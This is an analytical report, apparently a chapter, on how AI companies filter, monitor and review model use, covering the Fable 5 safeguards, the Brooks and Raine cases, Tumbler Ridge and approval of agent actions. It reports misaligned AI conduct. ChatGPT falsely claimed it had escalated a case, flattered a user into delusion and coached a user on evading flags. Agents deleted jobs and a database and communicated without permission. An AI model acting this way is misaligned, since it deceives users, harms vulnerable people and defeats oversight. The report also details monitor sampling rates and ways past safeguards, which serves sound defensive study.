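Anthropic was less open at first about requests concerning AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would quietly give weaker answers to such requests. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologized. In a post from its developer account, reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it warned that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean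 more false positives for a while. This is a valid reason to hide a safeguard from people who are probing it, but it has little force for someone in distress, who usually isn't trying to defeat the router.

A request that the safeguards fail to flag still goes to the strongest model. Three days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a US government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to it. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, and the model had identified software vulnerabilities and in one case written code to exploit one. Access returned after about two weeks of review.

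Anthropic's launch figure, fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, doesn't separate mistaken fallbacks from correct ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in tests. If the new classifier correctly identifies which requests need a fallback, at least that share of the earlier biology fallbacks was unnecessary. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch so that it could release the model for other uses sooner.

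The remaining errors can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for some requests, including biology requests, that its classifiers block before any answer appears. The charge is meant to deter coordinated attacks. The categories where Anthropic charges do not include cybersecurity. It says that false positive rates are lowest in those categories, but it does not publish the rates.

### Wider access for verified professionals

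Some requests remain ambiguous from their text alone, however good the classifier is. Anthropic notes that scientists developing captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner might ask for help with the same step. Information about the person asking can distinguish the drug developer from the poisoner.

OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, Daybreak, has the following levels, according to OpenAI:

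| Access | Who can get it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Nothing |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations doing defensive work | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialized cybersecurity models |

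Individuals must verify their identity and use a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to use their access. Approved users also have to switch Daybreak on, and organizations aren't allowed to extend it to their customers. Because of these limits, independent researchers generally can't get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models.

Anthropic offers similar programmes. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, and security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on Opus. Neither company can tell from verification how an approved person will use an answer, so both keep some safeguards in place.

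### Evidence of benefit to users

The most detailed results are about users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's October update produced 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its guidelines in recent real traffic. Clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers in those about suicide and self-harm.

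The clinicians' comparison gives a rough idea of how much the router could help, since it was sending messages from GPT-4o users to GPT-5. If the router had recognized 80% of those conversations, undesired answers would have fallen by about 42% (0.8 × 52%). But OpenAI does not report what share it recognized. The conversations in the comparison were also unusually hard, and pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

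Most of the improvement seems to come from training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model before and after the update, with no router involved. The model's score on difficult mental health conversations rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

These figures all measure the quality of ChatGPT's answers. They don't show whether users fared better, for instance whether more of them called a helpline or fewer harmed themselves, and they don't separate the router's effect from the model's. OpenAI's published results therefore contain no direct evidence that safety routing has helped people in crisis. OpenAI could test whether it does by randomly rerouting half of the borderline conversations, where it is unclear which model would do better, and asking consenting users how they are a few weeks later.

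## What can monitoring find after an answer has been sent?

Monitoring can find some kinds of harm that nobody could recognize earlier, because it can take days and draw on many conversations and accounts. A filter or router has only seconds to judge a request, usually from a single conversation.

### Harm spread over many messages

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there by mistake. A developer might run the same search on her own app, so a filter checking a single request would have little evidence of misuse. The number of apps and the break-ins that followed make the purpose much clearer. Anthropic also linked the criminal to several others in the same operation by comparing their methods and aims, although the others used their own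 tools and had seemed unconnected.

Harm to the user can build up in the same way. One answer praising a user's mathematical idea does no damage, but thousands of such answers can help convince him that the fate of the world depends on the idea.

Grouping messages by account can even make a poor classifier useful. Suppose a classifier catches only 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which would make it nearly worthless as a filter. The company instead looks for accounts with at least ten flags in a week:

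| Messages in a week | Expected flags | Chance of ten or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmless | 2 | 0.004% |
| 200 harmful | 20 | 99.6% |

The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that one false alarm doesn't make the next more likely. A novelist who spends a week on a poisoning scene may set off the classifier dozens of times. Repeated flags are good evidence that an account is unusual, but someone still has to find out why.

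### From the log to a decision

Without a log of what a model did, even an obvious accident can remain unexplained. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive computing clusters. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record of what the agent did.

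Running a capable model over the whole log is expensive, so a company may check only a sample. When Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude, one monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other API traffic that involves tools. Another monitor, which reads only the model's output, covers some of this traffic in full. A 0.2% sample is enough to find common problems, since it will include about 20 instances of a fault that occurs 10,000 times a week, but it has only a 1 in 500 chance of catching a single disastrous action. It therefore makes sense to check all of the riskiest traffic and sample the rest.

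The flags come from the same kinds of classifier that filters use, though a monitor can use a larger and slower model because no user is waiting. For child abuse material, OpenAI uses a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Flags also come from user complaints. The company can then group the flags by account, and group accounts that share a payment card or send nearly identical prompts.

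Most flags will still be false alarms if harm is rare, so a second check has to thin them out before anyone reads them. Anthropic's second check on its internal monitors cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems, according to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That may still be a good trade, because Anthropic's researchers read only about 50 cases a week. Suppose the monitors produce 100,000 false alarms and 100 correct flags in a week, and the second check keeps 40 of the correct ones:

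| | Correct flags | False alarms | Real problems in 50 cases read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second check | 100 | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| With the second check | 40 | 541 | 3.4 |

Even though the second check discards most real problems, it raises the number the researchers find from one every 20 weeks to three or four a week. The tradeoff is much worse if the check always discards the same kind of problem, because then nobody will ever see that kind. This is thezvi's main worry about the check.

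The company finally has to choose how to respond. A warning does little harm to an innocent user, so it needs less evidence than a ban. A restriction, such as the extra checks that OpenAI can place on an account with many flagged requests, falls in between. But bans make sense only when the account's owner is causing the harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The right response in that case is to cancel the key and warn its owner, which is also a victim. And if a model keeps encouraging delusions, the company has to fix the product, because banning the deluded user would remove the evidence of the problem without fixing it.

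### Privacy and customers who allow no logs

A log that can reveal a month-long pattern also contains a month of people's medical worries, business plans and family quarrels. The longer a company keeps its logs, the more a thief could steal. Some business customers have therefore negotiated zero retention, which means the model's developer doesn't keep their requests and answers.

Filters still work for customers who choose zero data retention, because they run before the text is deleted. But the developer can't connect requests these customers make on different days. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, mainly to catch cyberattacks and weapons projects spread over many requests. It therefore plans to override some customers' preference for zero retention.

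Anthropic also argues that retention protects its customers. It has seen attackers use a stolen account or API key against the customer's own systems, staff or clients, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This is a good argument for most businesses, but it may not help a hospital or bank whose own rules forbid storing records with a supplier. ai.rud.is expects some highly regulated customers to leave.

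Anthropic's arrangement that lets customers store the logs themselves avoids part of the conflict, but probably makes it harder to link accounts that belong to different customers. Another compromise is to delete the text but keep a weekly count of flags for each account. The counts reveal far less than the messages and can still show a problem getting worse over several months. However, a record of 20 self-harm flags next to someone's name is sensitive even without the messages.

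### What the published figures count

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures twice a year on a page called the Transparency Hub. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported nearly eight times as many for the following six months:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
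| Appeals | 52,000 (3.6% of bans) | 398,000 (3.5% of bans) |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 (3.3% of appeals) | 42,000 (10.6% of appeals) |

These figures don't show whether Anthropic is finding a larger share of the misuse. That share would be

misusing accounts banned ÷ all misusing accounts

and nobody knows the number on the bottom. If misuse grew tenfold while bans grew eightfold, Anthropic would be finding a smaller share than before. The number on top is uncertain too. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking other terms, including its rules on which countries may use Claude, and one person with a script can open thousands of accounts.

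If bans overturned on appeal were mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in early 2026. If bans that weren't appealed were mistaken equally often, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. The overturn rate tripled while the share of people appealing hardly changed, which suggests that the additional bans were less accurate, though Anthropic may also have become more lenient in judging appeals.

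The child-safety figures have a similar problem. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads with known abuse images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers. The large share of known images could mean that most of the abuse images people upload are already in the databases, or equally that known images are much easier to find. The figure for late 2025 was 5,005, but it counted pieces of content, not reports, so the two numbers don't show a threefold rise.

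Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 gives much more detail about far fewer cases. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its cases involve Russian spies, commercial spyware makers and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical misuse, so the report can't show how common any of these activities are.

To estimate what share of misuse it finds, a company would have to examine accounts that its monitors did not flag. Suppose it correctly bans 10,000 accounts for misuse, then carefully examines 20,000 random accounts from the 10 million that remain and finds 10 that misuse the product. This would suggest that the monitors missed about 5,000 misusing accounts and found about two thirds of the total. With only 10 cases in the sample, the estimate is rough, and the true share could plausibly be from 52% to 81%. Outsiders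 would still learn more from a rough estimate than from the number of bans. The method intrudes on privacy, because staff or a model must read the conversations of thousands of people whom nobody suspects.

OpenAI has published figures for how common some problems are. According to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the company estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week. If OpenAI also published how many of those people it had helped, readers could use an estimate like this to calculate the share. Georgetown Law (2025) criticizes OpenAI for not detailing its method and notes the company's warning that later figures may not be comparable.

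### The filters that left no record

Anthropic's most serious known monitoring failure was on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run there. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin's account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic now thinks someone who wanted to build a biological weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

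The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking, and it also switched off the recording of flags, so there was nothing for a reviewer to look at. The transcripts themselves survived, which allowed Anthropic to investigate afterward. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine what people had written during the eleven months, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

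| Source of the marked transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not part of the manual review |
| Deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had either a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges.

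This is fairly strong evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that none of them did, because a single dangerous project could be among the transcripts that Sonnet 5 failed to mark. Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. It also corrected its February Risk Report, which had not considered these platforms, and raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low".

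Counting flags might have exposed the problem within days. Anthropic's newest filters refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and at that rate 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags. If a platform with tens of thousands of users produces no flags, a broken filter is a far more likely explanation than good behavior by every user. Anthropic could also have sent a daily test request that the filters should block. Either method works only if it doesn't depend on the setting that switches the filters off.

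In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models they had no right to use. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes, but by then the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks.

### Allan Brooks and the flags nobody used

Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT contained many warning signs but drew no response. Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking with the chatbot in May 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) describes how it convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technical infrastructure was in danger. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's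 chatbot Gemini.

Brooks then told ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. It answered that it was escalating the conversation, and later that the case was "marked for human review" as a serious incident. Both claims were false, because ChatGPT has no way to trigger a review. OpenAI confirmed this to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission.

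Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reproduces the correspondence. Brooks reported a severe psychological impact and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT called him. When he objected that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for someone from the safety or legal team, OpenAI sent him general advice about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt went no better. Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and often aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis.

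Adler then ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with researchers at MIT and released publicly earlier that year. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Judging how useful these flags would be also requires the rates for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot can agree constantly in harmless ones too. But flags at this rate over 300 hours should at least have prompted a review of the account.

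Adler produced these flags months later, so they show what OpenAI could have detected, not what it did. He told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", while Landymore points out that OpenAI had never said it was using the classifiers on live conversations. Brooks's emails are clearer evidence of a failure, because they reached the company and described the harm in plain words, so no classifier was needed. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, according to The Manitoban's *ChatGPT’s culpability in inducing AI psychosis*.

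### The flag counts in Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, make a stronger claim, that OpenAI's systems recorded the danger while it was happening. The following numbers are allegations from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers wrote:

| Alleged in the complaint | |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
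| Flags with a score over 50% | 181 |
| Flags with a score over 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Conversations that OpenAI's systems stopped | None |

If these numbers are right, they show why a company should count flags by account. A filter that acted only on scores above 90% would have missed 354 of the 377 messages, but the weekly count rose roughly eightfold. The complaint also alleges that the last photograph Raine uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm. Months of earlier messages would have made the photograph's meaning clear. If the company deleted its log after 30 days, it would need stored weekly counts to see the whole rise.

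OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued in its answer to the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both sides' figures could be correct. The model can suggest getting help after each worrying message, as if it were the first, while nobody acts on the fact that there have been hundreds.

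It isn't obvious what OpenAI should have done about such a pattern. Ending the conversation might leave a desperate person alone, and calling the police can go badly wrong. In August 2025 OpenAI flagged users' threats to harm other people but did not refer conversations about self-harm to the police, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). A company has to decide how it will respond to flags before they arrive, because otherwise nobody is likely to act on them.

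A company can also miss the significance of what its staff see in its own laboratory. According to a letter to Anthropic from the US congressman Greg Casar, a team at OpenAI saw its models communicating without permission in late May 2026, but nobody passed on how significant this was. In July, hundreds of agents in OpenAI's tests joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Better detection helps little when the company rarely acts on what it detects. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of users in serious trouble, but the company responds in time to only one flag in ten, so it helps 8% of those users. Raising the detection rate to 95% would increase this to 9.5%, while responding in time to half of the existing flags would increase it to 40%. A company could measure its response by following a sample of correct flags and recording how many led to any action and how long that took.

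## When does human review prevent harm?

A person usually decides how to respond to a flag, and "human review" covers two different jobs. A reviewer reads flagged conversations after the model has answered, which may be too late to prevent harm. An approver decides whether an agent may act before it does so, which is early enough to prevent harm, but may approve the action without checking it.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

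The large chatbot's filter flags about 101,000 exchanges a day, of which 950 are harmful. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged exchanges takes about 8,400 hours, so the company needs about 1,200 reviewers who each read for seven hours a day. In five minutes, a reviewer can read one exchange and a little of what came before it, but not weeks of conversation.

Suppose a second automated check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones:

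| | All flags | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 950 | 855 |
| False alarms | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers needed each day | About 1,200 | 22 |
| Share of cases that are harmful | 0.9% | 46% |

The drawback is that 95 harmful exchanges a day go unreviewed. On the other hand, reviewers may do better when nearly half of the exchanges they read are actually harmful. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for target objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading conversations is a different task, but boredom probably affects it too.

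Small staff shortages turn into long delays. Twenty reviewers can read 1,680 cases a day, which leaves 175 more unread each day. After a month the backlog is 5,250 cases, and if staff read them in order of arrival, a new case waits about three days. That delay hardly matters for a fraud that runs for months, but it is too long to stop someone who plans to hurt a person tonight. Reading the most urgent cases first helps if the software that ranks them can identify which ones are urgent.

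### OpenAI's review team

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for self-harm or distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "a small team" that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that can ban accounts.

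OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI investigates a limited number of escalated cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

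The post does not give the number of reviewers, their caseload or the waiting time for a case. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content. That would be unsurprising for a product with over a billion weekly users, since even the invented chatbot needs 22 reviewers after a very good second check.

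People also read ChatGPT conversations for purposes other than safety review. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe workers who read users' prompts, some of them very personal, to help improve OpenAI's models. Someone may therefore have read a conversation without anyone having judged whether the user is dangerous.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a user in British Columbia for conversations about gun violence and banned the account, but did not tell the police. OpenAI accepts these facts, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April 2026 for not alerting the police, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports.

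What happened inside the company is disputed. The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police and that OpenAI decided against it (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). British Columbia, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the staff (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). Other plaintiffs blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies their claims (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

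After the ban, the user opened a second account. Most public information about it comes from Mark Follman of Mother Jones magazine, who told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the ChatGPT history. According to Follman, ChatGPT explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged the earlier content and advised the user to present violence as fiction or as a hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT sometimes refused violent requests, but the user got around this by repeating or slightly rewording the requests.

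On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home and then an educator and five students at a school in Tumbler Ridge, before dying by suicide.

Thirty new plaintiffs sued around the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). On September 21 the province itself sued in San Francisco, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

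OpenAI detected the danger on the first account and banned it, but a ban only takes a product away from a person who may be dangerous. It also ended the conversations in which OpenAI could see the danger. The second account is harder to judge, because OpenAI has not answered Follman's question about whether its systems ever flagged it. If they did, the review failed. Otherwise, more reviewers would not have helped, and the failures were that OpenAI didn't recognize a returning user and that the model gave the advice it did.

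The public record does not establish the province's claim that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. About eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, and a police visit might have led to help, to a search for guns or to nothing. The full chat history would show how specific the early threats were, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share it with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

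OpenAI says it has since improved its detection of people who return after a ban, and that under its current rules it would refer the first account to the police. Under those rules, a threat can count as imminent and credible even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time. A stricter reading of "imminent" would exclude many people who are months away from acting.

### More than 200 police referrals

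OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about two a day, or one for every five million weekly users. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not report how many referrals led to arrests. It would also help to know how many escalated cases OpenAI decided not to refer, and what happened in those cases.

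As evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a report about a farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The man left custody on August 13 after 54 days, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Police must therefore have arrested him in June, so this referral isn't one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

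The objection has some force whether or not OpenAI is right about the farmer. A threat can mean something different if the chatbot had proposed a story, and the Tumbler Ridge transcripts also make little sense without the chatbot's messages. The referral may have saved a child if OpenAI is right about the farmer, but if it is wrong, an innocent man lost almost two months of his life. Reviewers therefore need much more evidence for a referral than for a ban, and an urgent case may not leave time for the extra reading.

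Reports of child abuse material are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. These cases are easier to handle because software can match many of the images with known ones, and US law requires companies to report them to NCMEC. With a threat of violence, staff have to decide whether to report it at all, and to which police force in which country.

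### Alerts to parents

Unlike a reviewer, a parent can go and talk to the child. OpenAI lets parents link their account to their teenager's. If its systems and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent without giving them access to the conversation.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts for its October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. Its testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, posed as teenagers and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that no alert arrived, even after conversations of up to an hour. In one conversation, the tester wrote of needing a plan "to end it". The wider tests produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

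OpenAI objected that the testers had not waited long enough, because a link between accounts takes several hours to become active (NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026)). That could explain some of the missing alerts. The Institute replied that several of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alert. It did not report how many accounts, so the share of crises that lead to an alert remains unknown.

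The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Waiting for a pattern makes sense for ambiguous remarks, since a parent who gets many false alarms will probably start ignoring them. But it is a bad rule when a teenager mentions a suicide plan once. A product can send a conversation to a reviewer after either many mild signs or one grave one. The tests also can't show whether the classifier missed the messages, a reviewer dismissed them, or the case was still waiting in a queue.

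### What an approver needs

Under the wholesaler's email policy, only the buyer's approval could stop the email telling the pallet supplier what a rival charges. Whether she stops it depends on how the product asks her:

| | Approval likely to fail | Approval likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees | "Send email to pallet supplier?" | The address, the full text and the document each price came from |
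| What she knows | That she asked for something about pallets | That the rival's prices are confidential |
| What time she has | It is her fortieth request that morning | It is one of a few that day, and the email waits until she answers |

Coding agents make it harder for human review to prevent harm, because an action that looks safe can have effects elsewhere. In the Replit replication, an agent wiped the live database by running the project's tests. A programmer asked to approve "run the tests" would normally say yes, and should. The request would be useful only if it included a warning that the tests delete tables in the live database, and software that could detect this could block the command instead.

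This is why confirmation did so well in ROGUE-AI, where the simulated user knew exactly what the task called for and never got tired.

### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic worries that people stop paying attention when they have to approve so many. But the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user refuses 70, those 70 could include all ten harmful requests or none. A better measure of whether review prevents harm is the share of harmful requests that users refuse.

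Many users let agents act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is a reasonable way to supervise file edits, but it doesn't work for deleting a database, because the deletion finishes before anyone can react.

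Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to make most decisions about whether to approve an agent's actions, instead of sending the user permission requests. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That miss rate is poor for a last line of defence, but clearly better than that of a user who has turned off permission requests and so catches none of these cases. We don't know whether the classifier does better than a user who still reads the requests, because nobody has published the human miss rate for the same cases.

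### Experiments on over-trust

People who can judge a case well on their own often stop doing so once a machine suggests an answer. In *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
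|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. These were specialists doing their own job, and they could see the whole image. Few people who approve an agent's commands are in as good a position.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found much the same with language models in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and immediately telling them whether they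 were right made them reject more of the wrong advice, but many still followed it.

Neither study had people approve an agent's actions, and the advice in both was wrong far more often than a good product's would be. Users of a good product may miss a larger share of errors than the participants did, because when errors are rare, people have more reason to trust the system and less practice at spotting its mistakes.

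Human approval works better when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when people alone outperformed the AI, and worsened results when the AI alone was better. A buyer fits the favourable case when she decides who may see a rival's prices, but not when a person or model that programs much better than she does asks her to approve a shell script.

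### The approver as a place to put the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person with little real control over an automated system can end up absorbing the responsibility when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. For example, a buyer may have to approve each email that a language model sends for her. If she clicks "approve" on the fortieth request and the email leaks a rival's prices, the software firm can point out that she approved it.

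In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators also criticized its software and safety culture. The case supports Elish only in part. The safety driver's role had a real function, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove well, which people are bad at doing.

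Naming an approver can still help, because someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to look at it, and the company can later find out who decided what. The argument about blame is most convincing when a company has good reason to think its approvers can't judge the requests but still counts their approval as a safeguard. A company can test its approvers by adding a few fake harmful requests, as airports test baggage inspectors by projecting images of weapons onto their screens. If approvers let most of the fake requests through, the approval step is mainly protecting the company.

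Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people for credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, an organization using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

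An assistant that searches contracts and sends email would normally fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. If a company used the same model to rank job applicants, the article would apply, but it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The company could train its staff and give them a stop button, and still not know whether they catch any errors.

### Making approval work

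The most effective way to improve human review is to ask for it less often. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 100 times a day. Considering each request carefully for two minutes would take over three hours, and nobody will do that. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The same reduction here would leave 16 requests, or about half an hour of review. Rules in code can approve plainly safe actions and reject plainly forbidden ones, so the person reviews only actions that are hard to undo and that depend on something only they know.

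The software that will carry out an action should supply the details shown to the person approving it. If a model writes its own summary of an email for a buyer to approve, a hidden instruction can shape the summary too, so that the buyer approves a description that doesn't match the message. The mail software already has the real address and text, and data-flow labels can show the buyer which document any prices in the email came from.

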